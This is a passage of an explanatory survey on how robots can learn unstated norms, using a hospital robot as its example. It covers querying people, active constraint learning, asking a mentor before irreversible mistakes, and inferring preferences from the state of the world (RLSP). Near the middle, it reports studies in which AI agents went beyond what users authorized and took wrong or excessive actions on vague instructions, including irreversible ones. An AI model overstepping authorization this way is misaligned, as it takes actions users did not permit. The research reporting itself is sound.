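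The default therefore needs a fallback that people already know is acceptable wherever the robot might use it. "Pull over to the nearest wall and stop" would be better than "stop" in most corridors, but it could leave the trolley across a fire exit. In a passage too narrow to pull over in, the robot would have to back out. Planning ahead would help. In the maze test, Chou and colleagues worked out alternative routes for the drone before it set off, and kept it out of positions from which a collision would be unavoidable. The hospital robot could similarly enter a narrow passage only when it could get through within a few seconds.

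But to plan for this, the engineers have to know that clearing the way is what matters. They can't learn that, or which walls are safe to stop against, from recordings without an emergency. A porter or the head nurse could explain both in a minute.

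## The case for asking people about untested situations

The hospital's engineers can learn about a rare situation without waiting for it to occur. They can create it, by having a nurse switch on a lamp or by staging an emergency in the corridor, or they can describe it and ask what a porter should do.

Either way can save a lot of time. With q at 0.3, the robot needed 15 emergencies to raise its probability for the norm from 0.1 to 0.95, which meant about 1,500 ordinary trips. A hospital could stage 15 emergencies in an afternoon. Asking is quicker still. Suppose the head nurse answers questions about norms wrongly 5% of the time, whether or not the norm in question exists. If she says porters must make way, her answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19. That is about as much evidence as eight emergencies provide, and it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.68. If another nurse agrees,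 and the two make mistakes independently, the probability rises to 0.98.

Staged emergencies are weaker evidence than real ones if the porters know someone is watching. Suppose an indifferent porter would carry on past a real team 30% of the time, but past a staged one only 10% of the time. Fifteen staged emergencies then give a likelihood ratio of 4.9, and the probability rises to only 0.35.

### Choosing which trip to request

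If engineers requested extra trips at random, the hidden constraint would not affect the expert's route on many of them. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) presents a method for finding the most informative trips. The method assumes that the expert takes the best route the constraints allow, and it chooses only where each trip starts and ends.

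The learner starts with a few demonstrations and checks every step against the KKT conditions. If the known constraints can't explain a bend in the expert's path at some step, the hidden constraint must be binding there. Each such step gives the learner a point on the edge of the forbidden region and the direction the edge faces.

The learner then fits a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to these points. The function is positive where a place is forbidden, negative where it is allowed, and zero on the edge. For every place, the process gives a best estimate of the function's value and a variance, which is small near the known points and larger far from them. The learner draws several complete functions from this distribution, each a different guess at the forbidden region.

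On the edge of each guessed region, the learner picks the point with the largest variance, then looks for a trip on which the expert's path would touch the edge there. Suppose the guessed region bulges into a corridor at that point. The learner draws a line parallel to the edge through a spot just inside the bulge, extends it both ways until it leaves the guessed region, and requests a trip from one end to the other. The shortest path runs straight through the bulge. The expert takes that path if the bulge is actually allowed, but if the guess is right, the expert has to bend around the bulge and touches the edge close to the chosen point.

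Where the edge curves inwards, a path along that line might never touch it, so the learner also tries a start and goal on a line perpendicular to the edge. The edge's shape isn't known beforehand, so the learner requests both trips, adds the results to its data, and repeats.

Qiu and colleagues compared this method with a baseline that uses random sampling. They scored each learned constraint by the share of randomly chosen points that it correctly marked as allowed or forbidden. Their results include these:

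| Simulated vehicle and obstacle | Random sampling | Chosen trips |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first obstacle | 0.9788 | 0.9996 |
| Unicycle, second obstacle | 0.9912 | 1.0000 |
| Unicycle, third obstacle | 0.9492 | 0.9956 |
| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 0.9423 | 0.9919 |
| Point moving in two dimensions, rectangular obstacle | 0.9692 | 0.9762 |

The baseline gets at least 94% of the points right, so these tasks are fairly easy by this measure. Most of the difference is near the edges of the obstacles, where it can matter a lot. For the third unicycle obstacle, the baseline misclassified 127 of 2,500 points, while the model learned from the chosen trips misclassified 11. The method gained much less for the rectangle.

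The expert in these tests was an optimization program, which can start a trip from any point the learner selects, but a porter can't always do that. For most of its start and goal points, the method requires only a 55% probability that the place is allowed, so it could easily select the middle of an isolation room as a porter's starting point. The engineers would learn a lot from the porter's refusal to start there, but the method learns only from completed trips.

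The method might find the isolation norm if the engineers made whether the lamp is lit one of the coordinates that describe a place. Since no recorded trip passes a lit lamp, the variance for such places should be high, which could prompt the learner, unlike the permissive methods, to request a trip past one. A nurse would still have to switch on the lamp for that trip.

### Other kinds of question

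In 2022, Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown published a Bayesian method that gives a probability distribution over possible constraints, so a learner can ask questions where it is least certain. Qiu and colleagues extended active constraint learning to continuous spaces with many dimensions.

People can also judge trips they would never make. In Papadimitriou and Brown's *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024), a person sorts trips into a few groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and indicates how far apart the groups are. This takes much less effort than comparing every pair. Three groups of ten trips already imply 300 comparisons between a better trip and a worse one. If trip i is in a better group than trip j, the model gives that preference the probability

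P(i over j) = e^(βRᵢ − m) / ( e^(βRᵢ − m) + e^(βRⱼ) )

R is a trip's average reward per step, including penalties for breaking constraints, and β measures how reliably the person prefers the higher reward. The margin m is larger for groups that are further apart. With β at 1 and no margin, a reward difference of 2 gives an 88% probability that the person prefers the trip with the higher reward. With a margin of 2, the difference has to be 4 to give the same probability, so the learner infers a larger penalty.

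In one of their simulated worlds, entering an orange region costs 10 and entering a red one costs 100, but you can't tell which is worse by watching an expert who avoids both. A nurse could teach a robot such a difference by putting trips through the quiet ward in the bad group and trips through a lit door in the very bad group. The robot would then learn that the isolation norm matters more. Someone would first have to produce those trips, presumably in a simulator.

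In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2020) describe a program that generates hypothetical behaviour it predicts will be informative and asks a user to rate it. This lets the program learn about dangerous states without anyone entering them. They tested it with simulated users on a navigation task and a car-racing game. The program relies on models trained on earlier data, so if that data included only unlit lamps, the program would be unlikely to generate a lit one.

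A robot can also ask directly whether something is allowed. Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh (2018) studied how to choose such questions for a robot that must not cause side effects its user hasn't permitted. Suppose a lamp is lit, and the only trip the robot knows to be acceptable takes eight minutes. Going through the lit door would take six minutes and using the staff lift would take seven, but the robot doesn't know whether either is allowed and can ask only one question. It should ask about the door. If the answer is no, it takes eight minutes when the lift might have allowed seven, so it loses at most one minute. If it asks about the lift instead, it could lose two, because the answer might be no when the door was allowed.

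This rule is called minimax regret because it minimizes the largest possible loss. It suits rare triggers because the robot doesn't need to estimate how likely the norm is. The same researchers' 2020 follow-up covers robots that know of no acceptable plan. Its method searches for a plan the user would accept, or a proof that none exists, with as few questions as possible. However, both methods concern what a robot may change, while the emergency norm requires the robot to do something.

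*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), which deals with AI agents that receive vague instructions, instead scores a question by how much the answer shifts the agent's belief towards the user's true goal. A score like this doesn't depend on how harmful a mistake would be. If the robot were equally unsure about the linen store and the lit door, learning the truth about either would count the same, although only a mistake about one of them could spread an infection.

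### Sending the learner to look

Yue and colleagues instead have the learner gather evidence by exploring for itself. They show that errors in an inferred cost come from errors in estimating how the world responds to actions and what the expert does in each state. Their BEAR algorithm sends the learner where exploring can most reduce an upper bound on the resulting error. Their other algorithm, PCSE, chooses from a smaller set of exploration policies that provably includes the optimal one. In their experiments, PCSE clearly outperformed other exploration strategies.

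In the hospital, exploring is a poor substitute for asking people. The robot may break a norm on its way to a new state, and it still has to wait for the event that triggers the norm it is trying to learn.

### Asking when mistakes are permanent

Most learning theory assumes that a learner can make up for any mistake later. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop this assumption. Their agent meets T situations one after another. In each, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μₜ be the probability that the agent's choice in round t avoids catastrophe, if none has happened before. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is

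μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. The agent never observes these probabilities. This is realistic, since a robot that drives through a lit door without spreading an infection cannot tell how close it came to spreading one. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question to approach zero as T grows.

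In general, an agent cannot reliably avoid catastrophe if the share of rounds in which it asks its mentor a question approaches zero. There are provably worlds in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. The proof divides situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so asking about one section gives no information about the others. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, a wrong guess in one version of the proof's example adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. But the agent never asks about at least nine sections in ten, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the million rounds is then roughly 1 in 77,000.

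The agent can succeed under two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that ordinary learning algorithms can handle. The mentor's advice must also carry over between similar situations, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here π(x) is what the mentor would do in situation x, and π(x′) is what they would do in another situation x′. The left side is the difference in safety between those two actions when taken in situation x, and it is at most L times the distance between the situations.

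The algorithm proposes an action from what it has learned so far, then finds the nearest situation in which it knows the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too far from the current one, it asks the mentor. Otherwise it usually acts, though it sometimes asks at random to improve its predictions. Learning makes mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how much risk each remaining mistake can add.

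Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that also have to earn rewards, and whose actions affect which situations they meet later. They compare the agent's whole run with a run by the mentor from the same start, so an agent that ruins everything early gets no credit for coping well afterwards. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, then the agent's total regret and its total number of questions both grow no faster than roughly

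T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The exponent is always below 1, so the agent gradually needs less help, but the guarantee improves very slowly. When n is 2, the exponent is 5/6, and halving the bound on the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question takes 64 times as many rounds. When n is 10, it takes about four million times as many. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is weak when n is large and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that recordings made in advance could help considerably, because the agent wouldn't need to ask about every kind of situation. The hospital already has such recordings, but they don't cover the situations in which the robot most needs help.

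*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) obtains a bound whose exponent doesn't depend on n. Its agent uses Bayesian inference with a prior that rules out very little, so it can't rule out that an event it has never seen will bring the worst possible reward from then on. When such an event lowers its expected reward far enough, the agent hands control to a mentor. Out of T steps, it uses at most about T^(2/3) log T to learn from the mentor, and hands over control for safety in only a constant number. The safety guarantee depends on how much weight the prior gives to the true environment. Priors this broad are also very hard to compute with, which is why Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian inference.

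A robot built on these ideas should stop and ask when it first meets a lit door. To do so, it has to recognize that the situation is unfamiliar, and the theory assumes that it can measure distances between situations perfectly. If the description of a door leaves out the lamp, the robot mistakes a lit door for a familiar one, as it would under the conservative default, and drives in without asking. Local generalization also fails in that case, because two situations with nearly the same description call for different actions.

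Detecting unfamiliar situations is an open problem. Plaut notes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that researchers have studied it widely for image classification but less for agents. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2024) summarizes a test of agents that ask for help when uncertain. Asking mostly prevented them from pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, but the methods had substantial weaknesses.

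The mentor must also be able to answer before the agent acts. A robot at a lit door can wait until it finds a nurse to ask. It has no time to ask when an emergency team is running towards it, so someone has to settle the norm for that situation beforehand.

### Triggers nobody has imagined

The most serious objection to asking is that a norm can be settled beforehand only if someone thinks of the situation that triggers it. If the engineers never noticed the lamps, none of the methods for choosing questions can choose one about them, and better ways of ranking questions don't help.

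An open question helps because someone who knows the place can think of situations the engineers might not. The engineers can ask a porter "What would ever make you stop on this route?" without knowing about the lamp. It probably works best to ask on the route itself. If norms are as specific to one scene as Malle and colleagues found, a general question about the hospital would miss many of them. A porter who walks the route with the engineers will see the lamp over the door and probably mention it.

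Porters also forget things, especially events that happen once in several years. When they leave something out, the robot has to notice for itself that the situation is unfamiliar, and have time to ask.

### Do the answers match what people do?

Answers about imagined situations can be a poor guide to conduct. In 1934 the sociologist Richard LaPiere described travelling around the United States with a Chinese couple. About 250 hotels and restaurants served them, and only one turned them away. LaPiere later wrote to ask these businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests, and more than 90% of those that replied said no. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one at the front desk, but the gap is still large. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) asked people whether they would give one mouse an electric shock to spare five others. People were about twice as likely to refuse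 when the choice was hypothetical as when they believed it was real, and their hypothetical answers did not predict their real choices.

This problem is less serious because the engineers want to know the norm, which includes what people expect of each other, rather than predict what porters will do. Suppose a porter says that nobody may go through a lit door, then goes through one on a busy night. The porter has reported the norm correctly, and a recording of that night would be more misleading than the answer. But answers can mislead too. A manager might state an official speed limit for trolleys that nobody keeps or expects others to keep, and the robot would then follow a rule that isn't a norm.

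*CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on AI agents that remember their users' preferences, models a question as having a fixed penalty and a fixed chance of getting a wrong answer. An appendix acknowledges that this assumption is nearly circular, because the model defines the true answer partly by what the user confirms. Norms are also defined to some extent by what people confirm. If every nurse agrees that trolleys must stop at lit doors and expects them to stop, the nurses can hardly be wrong about the norm.

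The model also treats errors as equally likely in both directions, as in the head nurse example. In practice, a nurse who isn't sure may say "better not". Suppose nurses answer "no" 99% of the time if a norm forbids entry and 30% of the time if none does. A "no" then has a likelihood ratio of only 3.3 and raises the probability of the norm from 0.1 to 0.27, while a "yes" divides the odds on the norm by 70. A robot that treated both answers as equally reliable would end up with too many prohibitions.

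When people are asked too many questions, their "yes" becomes unreliable. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic introduced a more automatic mode partly because of this approval fatigue. The figure doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the requests, since most may deserve approval. Suppose, though, that a busy nurse approves every acceptable request and also 70% of those that break a norm. If the robot starts with a 90% probability that going through a lit door is forbidden, her "yes" lowers this only to 86%, so it should still stop. Asking about trivial matters therefore makes the answers to important questions less useful, in addition to the burden of each question.

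### Do AI agents ask?

Recent tests of AI agents that use computers give some evidence of how often current systems ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models, each with a tool for asking the user, attempted 100 office tasks whose instructions left out something important. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, they first did so about halfway through the work on average, which could be too late if an earlier step can't be undone.

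In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stay within what a user has authorized. Agents went beyond it in 19.2% of runs overall, 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing the task, and 21.6% of runs where they did not. This fits the case for asking, but it doesn't prove that asking caused the difference, since agents that consult people may be more careful in other ways.

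Ji and colleagues ran the most detailed test. They wrote 32 versions of the instructions for each of 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a project. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The computer environment and the correct action stayed the same. Five combinations of model and software attempted every version, with no human approving individual steps. They asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. When they acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of cases.

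The agents asked more often when the target was unclear. But when they acted, 67.9% of runs were fully correct if the instructions named one exact target, compared with 8.6% if the description was vaguest. The software around the model also affected how often it asked. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own software but in only 10.5% in another program, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect the difference comes from whether the software gives the model an explicit way to ask. Several of the models were small, so stronger models might do better.

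Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread to shared systems and be irreversible (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). Ji and colleagues' explanation is that an unclear target gives an agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of two branches to delete, whereas danger alone doesn't show the agent that it is missing a fact. An instruction to take medicine to the laboratory also has a clear action and a clear target, so an agent with the same habits would have nothing obvious to ask about when it reached the lit door.

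## The case for reading norms from how the world was left

A robot with nobody to ask about norms can still infer some of them from its surroundings. The condition of the hospital's corridors partly reflects how people have behaved there for years. If an uncracked glass vase stands on a low table in a busy corridor, people have probably been steering around it. The robot can infer this on its first morning, without a recording of anyone near the vase.

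A broken vase stays broken, so an intact one is evidence about every earlier occasion when somebody could have knocked it over. Suppose people pass the table ten times a day, and someone who didn't care would break the vase on 2% of passes. After 26 days, a single look at the intact vase provides as much evidence as the 255 recorded triggers the robot needed to be 95% sure of a norm when q was 0.02.

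Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. In their main example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase on the way. The vase is intact when the robot starts work. Relatively few of the ways Alice could have acted in the room would have left it intact, so she probably cared about it.

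### Adding up the possible pasts

The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), uses as evidence only s₀, the state in which the robot finds the world. Alice had been acting for T steps before that, and the robot saw none of them. Her reward in each state is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases and whether she is standing on a carpet. The robot has to find the weights, θ.

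The model of Alice is close to Scobee and Sastry's model of an expert, who favours higher rewards but doesn't always take the best option. The robot also knows how the world responds to actions, so for any weights it can calculate the probability of a complete past, τ. The probability of the observed state is the sum over every past that ends in it:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), over all pasts τ that end in s₀

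RLSP searches for the weights that make this probability highest. It starts with a guess and calculates how likely each past is, given the guess and the observed state. It then treats each past as a demonstration, works out how that demonstration would change the weights, and averages the changes, with more likely pasts counting for more. It adjusts the weights using this average and repeats.

For a small example, suppose Alice had two equally short routes, one of them through the vase, and that breaking it would cost her w. Then

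p(vase intact | w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

This probability is 50% if w is zero and 95% if w is 3. It keeps rising as w grows, so on this evidence alone the best w would be infinite. Shah and colleagues prevent this with a Gaussian prior on the weights. If the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the best w is about 0.40.

A robot that followed only the inferred weights would usually leave everything alone, because the weights were inferred by assuming that Alice had arranged the world as she liked it. To get the robot to the purple door, Shah and colleagues multiply the weights in her instruction by a constant λ and add them to the inferred weights.

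### Penalties for change

A robot could also keep the vase intact by avoiding changes in general, whatever Alice wants. Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with two policies of this kind and with a third that follows the instruction literally.

One policy penalizes deviation, meaning any difference between the features of the current state and those of the state the robot started in:

R(s) = R_instruction(s) − λ‖f(s) − f(s₀)‖

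The other penalizes lost reachability, an idea that Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018. The robot loses reward if its actions make other states harder to reach than if it had done nothing. Smashing a vase makes every state with that vase intact permanently unreachable. Moving a chair incurs only a small penalty, because the robot can move it back.

Shah and colleagues built five small grid worlds, one of them with an easy and a hard version:

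| World | Instruction only | Deviation penalty | Reachability penalty | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
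| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the toy train world, a train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot with the deviation penalty broke the train immediately, because a broken train's location stops changing. RLSP put no weight on the train's location, because caring about it would not help explain what Alice left behind.

In the apple world, the robot receives no instruction. Two apples lie in a basket that was empty when Alice began. RLSP inferred that she wanted apples in the basket and picked more, while the robot with the deviation penalty did nothing.

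In the battery world, the train stops after ten steps without a new battery. Alice began with two batteries and one is left, but the train is still running. Her instruction mentions the train in the easy version and only the purple door in the hard version. Both penalties count taking a battery as damage. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and delivered the battery. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, because the two explanations fit the observed state almost equally well.

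A penalty for change can stop a robot from doing harm, but it can't prompt the robot to act. The apples and batteries examples show that RLSP can learn norms that require action, because it can infer an obligation from the results of people meeting it. In the hospital, an emergency cart that is always fully stocked suggests that someone has a duty to restock it. Shah and colleagues are not sure they want robots to learn obligations this way, because a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one it was given.

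Each world isolates one property, and the designers supplied both the features and the rules of movement. The results therefore show what each method can do in principle, but not how often it would succeed in a real building.

### The vase that nobody passed

In the last world, Alice starts in the bottom left corner. The vase is far from her shortest path but on the robot's path to the purple door. Given Alice's starting position, RLSP infers a weight close to zero for broken vases, and the robot walks through the vase.

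Now suppose Alice would have had to go out of her way to break the vase, and the route through it would have earned her six fewer units of reward than the direct one. Even if she didn't care about the vase, she would have left it intact with a probability of 99.75%, and caring can raise this only to 100%. With the same prior and arithmetic as before, the best w falls from 0.40 to 0.0025.

Shah and colleagues then repeated the test, giving RLSP a uniform prior over Alice's possible starting points instead of telling it where she had started. This time the robot avoided the vase. Some of the pasts it considered now began at the purple door, from which her shortest path would have gone through the vase. In those pasts an indifferent Alice would probably have broken it, so the intact vase became evidence that she cared. If one starting point in ten offers an even choice between going through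 the vase and taking another route, and Alice has no realistic chance of breaking it from the rest, the best w is about 0.03. This is still small, but it is more than ten times the earlier figure, and it is enough if the robot loses very little reward by going around the vase.

This success is rather lucky. The robot spares the vase because it doesn't know where Alice started, and it would break the vase if it knew. The extra knowledge makes it behave worse because a weight near zero can mean either that Alice doesn't mind or that she never had the chance to show that she does. RLSP's single best estimate doesn't distinguish between the two, and the planner treats both as permission. When past events gave no opportunity to break a norm, the method defaults to allowing violations of it.

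Shah and colleagues also describe a version that samples many possible sets of weights. They did not pursue it because it was slower and noisier. They suggest, however, that a robot could use the samples to plan cautiously or to decide what to ask Alice. The robot's uncertainty about the vase would then resemble the uncertainty about lava in inverse reward design.

In the other worlds, the uniform prior changed the weights somewhat, but the robot still behaved well. The penalty for breaking the vase in the first room became smaller, because many starting points would have given Alice no chance to break it. The prior also corrected a mistaken inference that Alice slightly liked carpets. RLSP had inferred this when it was given her starting point, because her likely paths crossed carpets.

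### How long people have been there

RLSP also needs a value for T, the length of Alice's past. If the assumed value is too short, the robot learns little, because one or two actions could have served many different goals. When the value was too long, the robot still inferred correctly what it should not do, because a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence of care. But it became worse at inferring what it should do, because picking only two apples in 100 steps suggests that someone didn't want apples very much.

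Assuming a long past hurt performance most in the battery world. With T at 100, the train could be running only if Alice had waited until the 98th step to insert the battery, which no one with a sensible goal would do. Even so, when T was wrong, performance declined towards the level of following the instruction alone, but not below it.

The results for prohibitions are good partly because the test used a case in which Alice did care about the vase. If she had lived there for only a week and avoided breaking it by luck, a robot that believed she had lived there for ten years would be confident of a norm that didn't exist. The hospital's engineers could reduce this risk by looking up when the ward opened.

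### Comparison with demonstrations

In the hospital, beds and trolleys line almost every wall, but a recess beside the lifts is empty. Suppose people would leave something there 80% of the time if there were no rule against it. Finding the recess empty then has a likelihood ratio of up to 5, which can raise the probability of a rule from 0.1 to 0.36. Finding it empty on three visits, far enough apart to be independent, can raise the probability to 0.93. The rule might exist so that trolleys can be moved there when an emergency team comes through, in which case the empty recess would hint at the emergency norm. It might also exist to leave room for a delivery every Thursday.

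The recess is weaker evidence than the vase because anyone can move a trolley out of it. If the recess is empty today, it may still have been blocked last month, while the vase's condition depends on everything that has happened since it was put there. A hospital's cleaners can also remove the evidence of a violation overnight.

Some violations leave no evidence. Hospital porters must not read the patient files they carry, but a file that a porter has read looks the same as one that nobody has opened. The condition of the files is therefore equally likely whether or not the hospital has this norm (a likelihood ratio of 1), however long the hospital has been open.

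Even children consider how hard evidence is to conceal when they interpret its absence. Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2021) found this in *What happened here?* by asking children which of two bowls someone had disturbed, without letting them see it happen. Lopez-Brau (2023) gives the example of upturned cups in *The Social Representation of the Physical World*. Lifting a cup full of rice will probably leave grains on the table, while lifting one with a few large stones in it may leave nothing. A clean table is therefore evidence that nobody touched the rice, but not that nobody touched the stones.

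The two kinds of evidence compare as follows:

| | Demonstrations | How the world was left |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | The recorded trips | As far back as traces last, possibly years |
| Actions | Visible step by step | Hidden, so the learner has to reconstruct them |
| Model of how the world works | Needed to compare the expert's route with alternatives, though the learner can estimate it from recordings | Essential for separating what people did from what happens by itself |
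| People observed | Known experts | Anyone who has been there, including visitors who don't know the norms |
| Norms that leave evidence | Those that somebody followed at a cost during a recording | Those where a violation leaves a lasting mark, or where compliance takes upkeep |
| Hospital example | The detour around the quiet ward | The empty recess by the lifts |
| Norms that leave none | Those whose trigger never occurred in a recording | Those where a violation leaves no mark, such as confidentiality |

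Neither source helps if nobody ever had the chance to violate the norm, for example because the hospital opened its isolation rooms yesterday.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses one framework to treat both demonstrations and the state of the world as choices. A demonstrator chooses one path from all possible paths, and the people who live in a place in effect choose its state from all possible states. In the paper's example, a robot sees a spotless carpet beside a paved path and can infer that people avoid walking on the carpet.

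RLSP adds up the probabilities of the pasts that could have led to a state, whereas Jeon and colleagues average the rewards of those pasts and then convert the average into a probability. Suppose ten pasts lead to a state, one with a reward of zero and nine with rewards of −10. If people follow rewards with a β of 1, RLSP makes this state about ten times less likely than one whose ten pasts all have a reward of zero, while averaging makes it about 8,000 times less likely. Summing seems to model careful people better, because they would have taken the one good path.

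### Simulating the past in larger worlds

RLSP sums over every possible past, which is feasible only in a small grid. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) introduced Deep RLSP, which samples possible pasts instead. It starts from the observed state and works backwards. One neural network predicts which action Alice probably took last, and another predicts the state she took it from. Repeating these two predictions produces a possible past.

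The program then starts from the beginning of that past and simulates forwards, using a policy that suits its current weights. It adjusts the weights according to the difference:

change in θ ∝ (average features of the backward runs) − (average features of the forward runs)

Suppose the current weights imply that Alice likes broken vases. The backward runs contain an intact vase, because they start from one, but the simulated Alice breaks it in the forward runs. The difference lowers the weight on broken vases. The weights stop changing when the two sets of runs match.

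A single state contains too little information for the program to work out which features matter, so another network learns a compact description of states beforehand. In the original grid worlds, where Lindner and colleagues supplied the features instead, Deep RLSP behaved like RLSP. It too learned nothing significant from the far-away vase, which they describe as the right outcome because the vase's condition is hardly evidence of anything. The 2019 paper had counted breaking that vase as a failure. Both judgments are reasonable, because the robot was right to learn nothing about the vase, but that didn't justify acting as if the vase didn't matter.

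The main tests used simulated bodies that had to balance or run. Deep RLSP received one or more states from a policy trained on the true reward and had to recover the behaviour. A simpler method, AverageFeatures, ignored the past and tried to keep the features close to those in the observed states. With a single state, the average scores were:

| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures |
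|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |
| Running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| Running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |
| Hopping, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 |

AverageFeatures, the simpler method, won three of the four tasks. A state sampled mid-stride at high speed already contains most of the information about the intended behavior, so reconstructing the past adds little. The scores are averages over only three runs each, and the pendulum scores varied enormously. Deep RLSP did better at a harder skill, balancing on a front leg, which it learned fairly well from one state. AverageFeatures produced nothing like it. In the battery world, AverageFeatures also wrongly learned that the robot should never use up a battery.

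Reading the world's condition is attractive because it can cover years, including triggers that no recording contains. Deep RLSP simulated only ten steps into the past, a serious limitation for rare norms, since ten steps would cover very little of the vase's history. Runs of up to 30 steps gave worse results, probably because small errors in the backward predictions accumulate.

Both versions also assume that one person produced the observed state, but in a hospital hundreds of people with different aims produced it. A vase that survived all of them is better evidence of a norm than one that survived because a porter was fond of it, which is evidence of a preference. Shah and colleagues suggest separating the weights that everybody shares from those specific to each person's task. Kim and colleagues later applied the same idea to demonstrations from several tasks.

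### How people read traces

People make inferences like these from very little evidence. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022) showed 40 participants floor plans of a room with up to three doors, up to three possible goals and a pile of cookie crumbs on the floor. Participants rated how likely it was that the person who dropped the crumbs had entered by each door and was heading for each goal.

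The model they tested sums over possible pasts, much as RLSP does. For each combination of door and goal, it computes the chance that a walker on each path an efficient walker might take would drop crumbs at that spot. Its predictions correlated at 0.94 with participants' average ratings. A statistical model using only surface features, such as the distance from the crumbs to each goal, reached 0.49, even though Lopez-Brau and colleagues had fitted it to participants' answers.

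In another experiment, participants drew the path they thought the person had taken. The doors and goals in these drawings had a correlation of 0.89 with the first group's ratings, which supports the idea that people reconstruct what happened and don't just judge by distance. When a different group saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one person or two had been there, the correlation with the model fell to 0.76.

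These experiments are about goals rather than norms, and the participants knew that someone had been in the room. A robot looking at an empty recess first has to work out that it is empty because of people.

Objects that people place deliberately are more direct evidence of a norm. Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2023), in *People can use the placement of objects to infer communicative goals*, studied objects that get slightly in the way, such as a rope across an entrance. Anyone could step over the rope, so it can't be meant to stop people physically, and the best explanation is that someone wants them to keep out. Participants in the United States and among the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon, made this inference even without an established convention. People could also remember what an object meant and use that meaning the next time they saw one.

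This gives the robot some evidence about the isolation signs that the recordings lacked, because somebody took the trouble to mount a lamp over certain doors. Suppose half of all doors with a special entry rule have such a lamp, compared with 5% of other doors. The lamp then has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the probability of some rule from 0.1 to 0.53, but it doesn't reveal what the rule is. The reasoning that works for a rope doesn't apply, because a lamp overhead isn't in anyone's way. The robot would have to know what people use warning lamps for. A box of gowns by the door would narrow the possibilities, but it could also mislead, because it suggests that people may go in if they wear one.

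Some norms, such as confidentiality, may leave no trace except people's reactions. *Inference from social evaluation*, by Davis, Allen and colleagues (2025), reports three experiments in which participants learned that someone had been praised or blamed and had to work out what had happened. They drew systematic conclusions about the person's actions, abilities and role. A robot that overheard a nurse scolding a porter for discussing a patient in the lift could learn a norm that it could not discover by inspecting the building.

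### Good conditions that nobody maintains

Some good conditions last without anyone's effort. People want the air to contain oxygen, as Shah and colleagues point out, but the oxygen is there in spite of what people do, so RLSP would fail to infer that they want it. Shah and colleagues consider this a minor problem for household robots, though possibly an important one for more capable systems.

Hospitals have such conditions too. A basement archive might be dry because the building stands on a hill. Nobody has ever had to keep water out, so the dry shelves are no evidence that anyone wants them dry. But a robot that rinsed its wheels there could ruin the records.

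The robot can also make the opposite mistake if it doesn't know what happens naturally. If it didn't know that dust settles by itself, it might conclude from a dusty vase that somebody likes dust.

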